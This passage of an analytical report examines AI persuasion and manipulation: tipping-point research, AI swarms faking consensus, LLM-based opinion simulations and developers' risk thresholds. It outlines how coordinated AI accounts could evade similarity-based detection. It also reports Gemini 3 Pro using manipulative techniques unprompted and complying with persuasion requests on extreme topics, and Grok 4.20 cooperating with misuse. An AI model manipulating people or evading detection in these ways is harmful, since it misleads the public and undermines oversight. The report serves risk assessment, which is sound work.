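People may learn a piece of news from a single friend, but they often want to see several others adopt a behaviour before they adopt it themselves. Researchers call this complex contagion. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an experiment by the sociologist Damon Centola in online health communities, in which a behaviour spread better through tightly connected clusters than through random connections. In a cluster, a person's contacts also know each other, so that person is more likely to hear from several adopters.

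If people adopt a belief only after several others share it, small campaigns have less effect, and large ones more, than a proportional estimate would predict. Say everyone has ten friends and will adopt a belief only if at least two of them hold it. If a chatbot persuades a random 1% of the population, only about 0.4% of people have at least two persuaded friends. If it persuades 10%, the figure is 26%. Persuading ten times as many people directly puts about 60 times as many in a position to adopt the belief from their friends. A campaign that concentrates on one community can reach 10% of people there even if it persuades very few people nationally.

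Centola has also tested how many determined people it takes to overturn a group's habit. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), 194 people joined ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired participants at random and showed both a picture of a face. Each pair earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who were told to always use the same alternative name.

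These committed minorities made up between 15% and 35% of a group. In the five groups where they were below 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they were at or above 25%, between 72% and 100% were using it. In one pair of groups, one extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

The 25% figure is easy to misuse. Nobody has a political or moral attachment to an invented name, and the participants were paid to match their partners, so they could earn more by switching once enough partners used the new name. Someone who opposes immigration earns nothing by agreeing with a stranger who supports it. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not universal. In their mathematical model, the threshold rises with the number of past interactions that people remember, and it is slightly higher if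 people favour the existing convention.

Estimates of the threshold from other settings vary widely. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites thresholds between 10% and 40%, but also evidence of changes in English and Spanish usage that began with as few as 0.3% of speakers. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) found that the threshold in their model could be very small if people were reluctant to change their views, and that it depended on group size in complicated ways. The conclusions of a threat model that treats 25% as a constant therefore depend mostly on that assumption.

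There may also be no tipping point if the other side has committed supporters of its own. In the model from *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, a committed group can suddenly win over the whole network as long as its committed opponents are below a critical share of the population. If the opponents exceed that share, each addition to the group brings only a small, steady gain. A sudden shift therefore looks less likely on a subject such as abortion or gun control, where both sides have many immovable supporters, than on a new subject where hardly anyone has taken a position.

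Even if the 25% threshold did apply to opinions, it would matter more for small communities than for countries. An operator would need 100 fake accounts to make up a quarter of a forum with 300 genuine active members, but 10 million on a platform with 30 million.

### Could AI agents fake a consensus?

A hundred accounts are well within reach of one person with an AI model. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), an article in the journal *Science*, 22 researchers argue that AI could make this kind of operation far more effective. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep stable identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. Their argument about fake consensus has five steps:

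1. One operator runs thousands of accounts that pursue the same goal but write in different styles.
2. Detection systems miss them, because those systems mainly look for accounts that behave too similarly.
3. The accounts join different communities, adopt the local slang and concerns, and test which messages get the best response.
4. By posting, agreeing and liking, they make an opinion look popular among people who seem to have nothing to do with each other.
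5. Real people move towards what they believe their peers think, and then spread the opinion themselves.

Some real-world evidence supports the first three steps. The AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView escaped suspicion, and the commercial operator that Anthropic discovered used Claude to coordinate its fake accounts. Neither case involved thousands of agents organising themselves. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) proposes measuring "swarm-like" behaviour by degree, partly because investigators may struggle to tell a largely autonomous swarm from a campaign in which people make the decisions and AI writes the text.

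The fourth step is arithmetic. If six of 20 real commenters support a proposal, it has 30% support. Adding 20 fake supporters raises that to 65%. Whether readers notice the increase depends on the platform, since most people see only a few highly ranked comments, not the full count.

The fifth step matters most, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* (Dolan, 2019) reports on research in which blog comments affected how much agreement readers perceived, which could in turn affect their beliefs about climate change. According to the University of Exeter's *Even when people's opinions are hard to change*, comments can alter how people interpret a political post without changing their opinions. A fake consensus might therefore change what people think is normal or acceptable to say before it changes what they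 believe.

It is unclear whether many voices persuade better than one voice that speaks as often. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people's opinions shifted more after talking to several AI agents than after talking to one. But *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage for messages from many sources once exposure was equal. That test used simulated people, so it is weak evidence about real ones. If the result holds for humans, the main benefit of using a swarm of accounts is that it can post more without being banned, and its effect should be estimated from exposure as usual.

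*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Lin Chen, Ziyi Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of AI agents in human groups. Groups of 24, with varying numbers of AI agents, described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. Members worked in random pairs and saw after each round how similar their descriptions were. With three agents, the group's descriptions ended up 8% more similar than in an all-human group. With eight agents they were 23% less similar, and with 12 they were 14.5% less similar. With 18, the group agreed about as closely as it did with three, but in the agents' style. People in mostly human groups described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, whereas mostly AI groups listed triangles and squares.

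Participants were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI wrote it, but this reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents. People in that group also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did. They seem to have conformed without being convinced, which is what a fake consensus would need to achieve. The agents had no instruction to push any particular description, but they shared a starting point because they ran on the same model, so the result is also a small example of correlated influence.

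However, the published numbers imply that each mixture of people and agents was tested in only one group. Groups of people differ by chance, and because the statistical tests compare individuals within the groups, they can't separate these differences from the effect of the agents. The rise, fall and recovery in agreement could look quite different in another set of groups. As in Centola's experiment, participants also had no prior opinion to defend.

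#### Objections to the swarm argument

Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and discuss several reasons they might not happen. The most important precedent is the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, which had no detectable effect on opinions. They suggest that AI could make such operations cheaper and faster, and note that Russia also wanted to spread distrust. But the Russian posts mainly reached a small group of users, many of whom already agreed with them. Cheaper writing doesn't solve that problem unless the accounts also win followers among people who disagree, and no published case shows a swarm of AI-run accounts doing so at scale.

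Another objection is that opposing swarms could cancel each other out. Schroeder and colleagues doubt this, because platforms tend to reward outrage and honest groups can't reply with deception or impersonation. These are good reasons to expect honest campaigns to lose to dishonest ones, but weaker reasons to expect any one dishonest campaign to win, since rival governments and parties can all run swarms.

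The article also cites Centola's experiment to support the idea that swarms might tip norms into action. The experiment supports the possibility of tipping in general, but it is too limited to support a forecast about political beliefs.

People may also come to distrust anonymous accounts and rely more on established news outlets or private groups. This would limit how far a swarm could persuade, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that it could also drive ordinary people out of public discussion. Telling people that a message came from an AI may protect them less than one might hope. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, and those who were told its origin were persuaded just as much as the others. That result may not apply to swarms, because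 20 supporters are no longer evidence that a view is popular once people learn that one operator runs them all, whereas a good argument is still good if a machine wrote it.

Fake consensus could also harm a society's judgement without shifting its average opinion. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow the same apparent consensus, the majority is right only when that consensus is right, and the operator of a swarm chooses the consensus. This is why Schroeder and colleagues worry about the loss of independent judgement as well as about particular false beliefs.

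### How a simulated population works

Researchers can't test a swarm on a real country, so they simulate societies instead. In traditional opinion models, each simulated person, or agent, is little more than a number representing an opinion. In a "bounded confidence" model, which *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) traces to work from around 2000, agents influence each other only if their opinions are close enough. Suppose the limit is 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and agents move a quarter of the way towards each other when they meet. Agents at 2 and 4 would move to 2.5 and 3.5, while agents at 2 and 9 would ignore each other. Over thousands of meetings, this rule can produce agreement, two opposing camps or many small groups, depending on the limit.

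In newer simulations, a language model controls each agent. The model receives a description of a person, such as a 58-year-old teacher who distrusts the government, along with that person's recent memories and the posts in their feed. It then generates the agent's next action, which can be writing a post, replying, liking or doing nothing. Unlike agents represented only by a number, these agents can respond to the wording of a message. Researchers still have to decide how reading a post changes an agent's opinion, and this choice largely determines the results.

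*IO Factory* shows how. In this system by Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote the *Science* article, 10,000 simulated civilians use an artificial social network. In half of the runs, the researchers add 1,000 accounts that belong to an influence campaign, and a hidden manager that directs them. When a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model rates it, and the system calculates the change in opinion by multiplying seven numbers:

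- how persuasive the post is
- how much the civilian trusts its source
- how easily this civilian changes their mind
- a discount for posts the civilian has already seen
- a general rate of change for the subject
- the direction in which the post pushes
- how confident the model is in its rating

With invented values of 0.5, 0.6, 1, 1, 0.1, −1 and 0.8, one post would lower a civilian's trust in public institutions by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation adds up hundreds of thousands of such steps. Over 13 pairs of runs, trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points more with the campaign than without it. In a separate set of runs, the campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each.

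These figures don't measure how persuasive a real swarm would be, as Olejnik and colleagues state explicitly. The researchers set the general rate of change themselves, and doubling it would roughly double the result. The formula also has no term for forgetting, although most of the effect of real conversations fades within months. The simulation is more useful for comparing assumptions, or for producing realistic traces of coordinated activity to test detection software, a use that Schroeder and colleagues recommend.

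### Calibration with human data

The obvious remedy is to base the rule for changing opinions on data from real people. Burmester's (2026) master's thesis, *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks*, does this with 46,846 discussions from r/ChangeMyView and the deltas users awarded for persuasive replies. Burmester trained a separate model on these discussions to judge how persuasive a message is, then converted its scores into plausible changes of opinion. Simulated bots then tried to influence simulated users about vaccination and climate change.

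Opinions moved quickly at first and then levelled off. Bots that imitated scientific authority were the fastest and most effective, while bots that relied on emotion did worse than the control conditions. The computing budget allowed only a few runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

A simulation calibrated this way is only as representative as its data. People on this forum probably reward evidence more than the average social media user does, which could explain why the scientific style won. Deltas also don't show how far a view moved, so the size of each step still has to be assumed. Experiments that measure opinions on the simulation's subject before, after and months later would provide better data.

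### Do simulated people respond like real ones?

Researchers can check simulations directly by giving real and simulated people the same treatment. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) did this with messages and chatbots that encouraged environmentally friendly behaviour. It compared about 1,200 Americans with an equal number of simulated copies based on their traits, and with 1,200 invented characters.

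After a conversation with a chatbot that did not personalise its arguments, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among the real people, 5.0 among the simulated copies and 10.1 among the invented characters. The researchers call this the "synthetic persuasion paradox". Basing the agents on real people cut the simulated effect by about half, but it was still more than three times too large.

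The simulation was also a poor guide to which strategies work best. The researchers used 15,000 simulated interactions to pick the four most promising of seven strategies. With real people, none of the more specific strategies clearly beat letting the model choose its own approach. If the strategies all work about equally well on humans, the simulation produced a ranking where none exists.

Language models can also predict a person's response without role-playing that person. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, four models read transcripts of conversations with real participants and predicted how far each one's belief had moved. The table shows the results when the models had no personal information about the participants. The actual average shift was 3.3 points.

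| Model | Average shift predicted | Correlation with actual shifts | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 0.46 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.5 | 0.41 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.1 | 0.44 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.2 | 0.38 | 21.3 |

The paper's summary describes the correlations as roughly 0.3 to 0.5 and concludes that models systematically underestimate the shifts. The detailed results clearly show underestimation only for GPT-4o. Gemini and Llama overestimated the average shift by more than half. DeepSeek's estimate was almost exact until it received personal information, after which it was also too low.

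Individual predictions were poor in every case. Guessing the average for every participant would typically give an error of about 22 points, and even GPT-4o's error was only about a tenth smaller. Errors about individuals partly cancel out when estimating an effect on society, so they matter less than an error in the average, which does not cancel. The choice of model alone moved the estimated average from 40% too low to 85% too high.

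### What newer tests show

The direction of the error may depend on whether the message is true. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* cites earlier work in which simulated agents drifted towards accurate beliefs regardless of the characters they were assigned. That might help explain why Doudkin's simulated people were so receptive to arguments about climate change. A simulation could also therefore understate the danger of a disinformation campaign, because its agents would resist falsehoods that some real people accept. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), the same work found that agents split into camps only when researchers instructed them to favour information that confirmed their views, which would make the polarisation a product of the instructions.

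Simulated tipping points vary even more. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) adapted Centola's experiment to groups made up entirely of language models. The committed group needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model. Someone who ran only one of these models could conclude either that a handful of fake accounts can change a society's conventions or that even half the population can't.

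*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) questions the common assumption that an agent's written character description controls its behaviour, and that one language model can therefore replace another. Models have their own opinions and tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* found that some groups of agents reached conclusions outside the range of opinions they started with, as if drawn towards a position built into the model. When a simulated public moves towards a campaign's message, the cause may therefore be the model's own opinions rather than the campaign.

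More encouragingly, the same paper describes *OpinioNet*, a system that combines language-model agents with outside events and a resistance to change, and that tracked real opinions on social media more closely than three traditional models did. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a range of other checks, including a simulation that reproduced the average results of a laboratory experiment on how groups search for good solutions. These results show that agents can imitate patterns of human behaviour that researchers have already observed. Forecasting the effect of a swarm is harder because it requires a correct estimate of how opinions would have differed without the swarm, and a model can track public opinion closely while being wrong about what caused it to change.

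Larger simulations don't solve this problem. *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (2026) was limited to 95 agents for its study of opinions on vaccination, while *IO Factory* has run with 100,000 simulated civilians. A bigger population reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct an error that all the agents share, such as reacting three times too strongly. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which simulates how AI advice affects opinions in groups, treats its results as hypotheses to test on humans.

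Researchers can run such tests by placing people and AI agents in the same small network. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) arranges 25 participants in a grid, where each sees statements from neighbours and repeatedly revises their own answer. The grid can contain only people, only AI or a mixture, and the human participants don't know which neighbours are AI. Comparing the all-human grid with the all-AI one shows whether a simulated group changes its mind as a human group does. Researchers could also publish a simulation's forecast for a mixed grid before any human takes part, which would be a much stricter test than matching known results.

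## How do AI developers and regulators turn test results into a risk judgement?

A company has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can know how it will affect society. Several leading developers set thresholds, which means they name an ability that would be dangerous, test for it before release, and add safeguards if the model has it. For manipulation, the test covers one conversation, but the risk judgement has to cover every step from that conversation to a social harm.

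### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, the company still calls that level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially.

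A model reaches the level if, through its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The result must also be "additional expected harm at severe scale", where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The framework doesn't quantify any of these terms. The next table lists the evidence each term would plausibly require and what the company's nine published studies on Gemini 3 Pro provide.

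| Wording | Evidence it would require | What the nine studies provide |
|---|---|---|
| "Systematically" | Similar effects across people, subjects and repeated studies | Clear effects in policy and finance, weak ones in health |
| "Substantially" | An effect above a stated minimum | Odds ratios, but no minimum |
| "Beliefs and behavior" | People act differently as well as answering differently | Petitions, small donations and stakes |
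| "High stakes contexts" | Decisions with serious consequences | Invented funds and supplements, and opinions on policy |
| "Additional" | A comparison with what a persuader could do without generative AI | One-sided information cards |
| "Severe scale" | An estimate of how many people would suffer, and how badly | Nothing |

Taken literally, "beliefs and behavior" excludes a model that gets people to act without changing their minds. The petition experiments described earlier suggest this can happen, since the chatbots drew signatures mainly from people who already agreed. Google DeepMind (2026) also says the level covers "direct human-AI interactions", which seems to leave out AI-written articles and adverts.

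"Expected harm" means the damage multiplied by its probability. If a manipulated election would cost a country $100 billion, a 1% chance of causing it is an expected harm of $1 billion, and a 0.01% chance is $10 million. Two experts could accept the same test results and still give estimates of expected harm that differ by a factor of 100, because the probability depends on steps that the tests don't measure.

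Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for the risk of AI systems undermining human control. It did not set any for manipulation, though it may add more levels later. A model that helped someone win a mayoral election by deceit might therefore cause considerable harm without reaching any level in the framework.

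### Slower harm and social defences

For a model that reaches the manipulation level, Google recommends "Security Level 2+" to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This level can include background checks on staff and a team that watches for insider threats. Google's framework gives two reasons against stricter measures that would hold back innovation: manipulation causes harm more slowly than other threats, and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

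These arguments are about how much to spend on preventing theft, and they don't imply that manipulation is harmless. The framework recommends the same security for the CBRN and cyber levels, but for different reasons. In the CBRN case, defences against some threats are hard to build, but the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. The framework recommends stricter security for the levels covering AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

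Slower harm gives a society more time to respond, but only if someone notices it. Even the eight-week study of covert persuasion was too small to reliably detect a one-point change in votes, so a slow shift could go unnoticed for a long time. Some harms are fast, such as the effect of a false story on the eve of an election.

The evidence on social defences is mixed. In the studies described earlier, immediate rebuttals and competition from other media seemed to weaken persuasion, while AI labels and warnings made little difference. Public defences also do little to protect an official from private pressure. The framework's argument is therefore reasonable for mass propaganda in a country with a free press, but weaker for the other threats.

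### How Gemini 3 Pro came out as "not reached"

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the new level two months after its introduction. The reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The company divided possible harms into process harms and outcome harms, following El-Sayed and colleagues, and focused on outcome harms because the framework is about capabilities.
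2. Its internal experts chose high-risk domains in which they judged severe harm to be "least remote". The report doesn't name these domains or describe a scenario.
3. In a study with 610 people in the UK, some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, with the option of using manipulative techniques. Others read cards with common arguments.
4. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards on most measures, but showed no statistically significant improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro.
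5. The results were not close to the alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the critical level as an early warning. The company concluded that the model had not reached the level.

The risk judgement depends mostly on harmful outcomes, which testers can't ethically produce, and much less on manipulative techniques, which they can count.

The manipulation level covers only misuse, so the company judged Gemini 3 Pro mainly on how well it persuades when told to. But in simulated conversations, the model used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor even when its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. That tendency could affect ordinary users even if nobody intends to manipulate them.

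The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is also weak evidence. Kowal and colleagues have criticised its imprecision, and a rough calculation supports their criticism. If 421 people talked to each model, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about ten percentage points, such as 45% against 55%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. For outcomes that applied to only some of the participants, the difference would have to be larger to have the same chance of being detected.

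The framework concerns harm compared with a world without generative AI, which even a precise comparison with the previous model would not measure. Suppose the odds that someone changes their mind rise by 20% with each new model. A study of this size would usually miss the change from one model to the next, but after five models the odds would be two and a half times as high. The increase would eventually cross a fixed alert threshold. However, Google allows itself to change a threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

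Google DeepMind has not published its alert threshold for manipulation, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it. The company says that its verdicts include a safety margin, and that it would have used the label "cannot rule out" if the evidence had left real doubt. For manipulation, the published evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, in one short study, the model was more persuasive than a set of cards, by an amount the company considers tolerable.

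Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. Yet in the test by Kowal and colleagues described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone on extreme topics, even without tricks to get round its safeguards. These results may be compatible, because the first is an average over a large and varied set of prompts, while every prompt in the second test was an instruction to persuade. The second is more relevant to a threat model of deliberate misuse, because a malicious user chooses the prompts that work.

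### A comparison with cyber attacks

The same Gemini 3 Pro report uses a very different method for cyber attacks. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and computer worms. It divided each attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to carrying out the attacker's final aim. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what every stage had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

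This makes it possible to translate an ability into a change in risk. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $400,000 for gathering information, and AI could do three-quarters of that gathering almost for free. The attack would then cost about $700,000, and the next step is to estimate how many more criminals could afford it. The estimates are rough because they depend on one or two people per case, but critics can see which figure they disagree with.

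The cyber tests also have two levels of difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in a set that tested individual skills, which put it above the alert threshold. That success did not carry over to a newer set that simulated complete attacks, where it failed all 13 challenges, and the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

Tests of manipulation have no equivalent of the second set, because a realistic test of the complete task would mean manipulating a real population. An experiment in which a chatbot changes someone's opinion is like a test of a single hacking skill. There are also fewer cases to learn from, because known influence operations that used AI have had little measurable effect, whereas security specialists can study successful attacks in detail.

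Other risks are also hard to estimate this way. In the same report, the company calls its estimates of harm from CBRN weapons "highly uncertain". It makes none for AI that automates AI research, because those threats are too abstract and have no historical data. But for CBRN weapons it at least had scenarios and could draw on a laboratory trial in which novices carried out physical tasks with an AI's help.

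### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports a highest odds ratio for belief change of 3.6, compared with a baseline without AI. This is the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. If 20% of people would change their minds after reading the cards used as the baseline, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that 47% would do so after talking to the model.

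A threshold based on an odds ratio would depend heavily on the choice of topic and comparison cards, which may partly explain why that effect sounds large to classify as safe. In the nine studies published a month later, Gemini 3 Pro reached an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthening people's beliefs about investments, a subject on which the cards had little effect. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on who wrote the cards. A threshold would be easier to interpret if the company kept the cards the same and published them.

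Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. This is more than it gives to CBRN weapons (12 pages) or cyber attacks (seven). The section has separate parts on threat models, the critical capability level, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and independent testing.

Most of the extra space goes to the capability assessment, which takes up about 11 pages. The threat models take up about one page, as they do for the other two misuse risks. The safeguards chapter has separate tests of how well the safeguards cover cyber and CBRN misuse and how well they withstand attempts to bypass them, but no corresponding tests for manipulation.

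### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation in two ways. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread widely and affect society as a whole.

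The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the second requirement. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, alongside CBRN weapons, loss of control and cyber attacks. The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It draws particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

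This definition is in some ways broader than Google's. It explicitly includes pressure on a few powerful people, and the influence doesn't have to happen in a conversation with the model. It also mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, so a developer can't dismiss a risk just because it wouldn't cause deaths or financial losses.

Besides test results, the Code requires signatories to develop scenarios of how the harm could come about, model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They may express the estimate in numbers or words. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and explain why.

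The requirements took effect in stages:

- **2 February 2025:** the ban on harmful manipulative techniques began to apply.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply to new models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
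- **2 August 2027:** models released before August 2025 also have to comply.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the provisions on manipulation, and Meta declined.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the signatories have complied, because signatories send their full risk reports to the Commission's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The public reports on Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 include manipulation tests and a verdict, but neither estimates the probability that the model would cause serious harm. A verdict of "not reached" might count as an estimate in words, but a very imprecise one.

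### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI was one of the first developers to set thresholds for persuasion. Its original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, made persuasion one of four risks the company tracked, each rated from low to critical.

In the GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, OpenAI compared the model's text with articles by professional writers on political subjects. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated its text as slightly above the boundary between low and medium risk. In a study of more than 3,800 people, voice conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human, and almost no effect a week later. OpenAI rated the voice risk as low.

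The website essay *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* uses this persuasion test as its main case. It argues that a reader should be able to follow the reasoning from the task to the result, and from there to the threshold, the safeguards and the judgement about the remaining risk. Without those links, it argues, a test starts to work "less as evidence than as assurance". In the GPT-4o case, a reader can follow the step from result to threshold because OpenAI had defined its risk levels by comparison with human writing. How the threshold relates to harm remains unclear, since matching a professional writer gives little indication of how many people would read the text or act on it.

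In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The new version tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

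Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because people have always persuaded one another, most political effects are gradual, and a society can in principle correct a false belief. Google gives similar reasons for moderate security measures but kept its threshold. The companies differ mainly in how they treat an uncertain risk. Google continues to test for it provisionally, while OpenAI reserves its framework for risks with a clearer path to catastrophe.

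OpenAI's criteria could exclude too much. A government that used AI to entrench itself in power might do enormous harm without causing thousands of deaths or a measurable economic loss, and the harm might be hard to reverse by the time anyone was sure of it. Usage rules and investigations work only after release, and only on OpenAI's own services. Without a test before release, people might first learn of a sudden jump in persuasive ability from outside researchers or an actual campaign. But OpenAI signed the EU Code, so it still has to assess manipulation for the models it offers in Europe, regardless of what its own framework tracks.

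### Other developers

Anthropic did not set a threshold for persuasion either, but gave a different reason. It acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. That was a fair description of the evidence at the time, though much larger experiments have appeared since. Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons.

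xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes manipulation and names a serious threat. Models that are better than any human at manipulating beliefs, it warns, could create large-scale disinformation campaigns or erode a society's ability to tell what is true. The only test in its manipulation section is a word game called MakeMeSay. One AI model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without saying it first, and loses if the other model guesses the word.

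Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against an older, smaller Grok model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. To win, a model has to steer the conversation towards an arbitrary word without arousing suspicion. xAI reasons that the game is particularly simple, so a model that does badly at it is unlikely to pose a significant risk. That would follow only if any model that can persuade people could also win the game, but a chatbot can argue openly for a political position without being good at covertly steering a conversation.

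A model that scores low on MakeMeSay may still be able to persuade people. Grok 4 won only 13% of its games, but it substantially changed people's private beliefs in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

Other results in the same system card may be more relevant to manipulation. When operators replaced the model's standard instructions in a simulated audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI describes the increase as a side effect of the model following instructions better. Grok 4.20 endorsed users' delusions in only 2% of test cases, compared with 4% for Grok 4 and 8% for Grok 4.1. The first result is relevant to deliberate influence campaigns and the second to harm to vulnerable users, but neither appears in the section on manipulation.

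Researchers in China drew the opposite conclusion from a different kind of test. Their frontier risk report of February 2026, mentioned at the start, uses a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. The report treats high success rates at reversing opinions as a sign of substantial risk to society. It selects its risk areas partly because they could escalate rapidly, whereas Google regards manipulation as comparatively slow.

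xAI infers low risk from failure in a game, and the Chinese report infers high risk from success in a conversation, but neither estimates exposure, persistence or action. The Chinese report's mistake is less dangerous, because an exaggerated warning leads to more investigation than false reassurance does. But if every capable model triggers the warning, it no longer helps anyone decide which models need extra safeguards.

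### Is a capability threshold the right tool?

The best argument for a threshold is that it makes a company test for manipulation. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with the same methods as its published experiments, which are among the most detailed public evidence on AI manipulation. A threshold also obliges a company to say in advance what result it would consider concerning, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result just before a launch. According to Google DeepMind (2025), a model that reaches a relevant critical level needs a safety case before its public release, which is a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

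Thresholds work best when an ability appears fairly suddenly and is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Persuasion does not obviously fit this description. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training a model with ten times as much computing power increased its persuasive effect by only about 1.6 points. Such gradual increases can still do harm, but any line between safe and dangerous models would be somewhat arbitrary.

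It is also unclear what a company should do once a model crosses the risk threshold. Training a model to refuse questions about making nerve gas barely affects ordinary users, but training it to refuse to persuade would also stop it from helping with a charity appeal or a doctor's advice to quit smoking. More targeted safeguards include requiring the model to be accurate, which greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and looking for networks of fake accounts. These are worth having however persuasive the model is.

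When a model has reached a critical level, Google may also consider whether competitors already offer a similar model with weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release. But small open models can already be made about as persuasive as older commercial ones, so every developer could make the same argument, and the whole industry could pass the threshold without any developer having to stop.

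The most important objection is that harm depends on how many people a system reaches as well as how persuasive it is. A chatbot that changes the votes of 10% of the 10,000 people it talks to changes 1,000 votes. An assistant that changes the votes of 0.1% of its 100 million users changes 100,000, yet it would look far less dangerous in a persuasion test.

Google considers the scale of a release only when it judges the remaining risk of a model that has reached one of its framework's levels. Under the framework, a model that has reached none of them is acceptable to release, however many users it will have.

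## How can a threat model connect a measured effect to large-scale harm?

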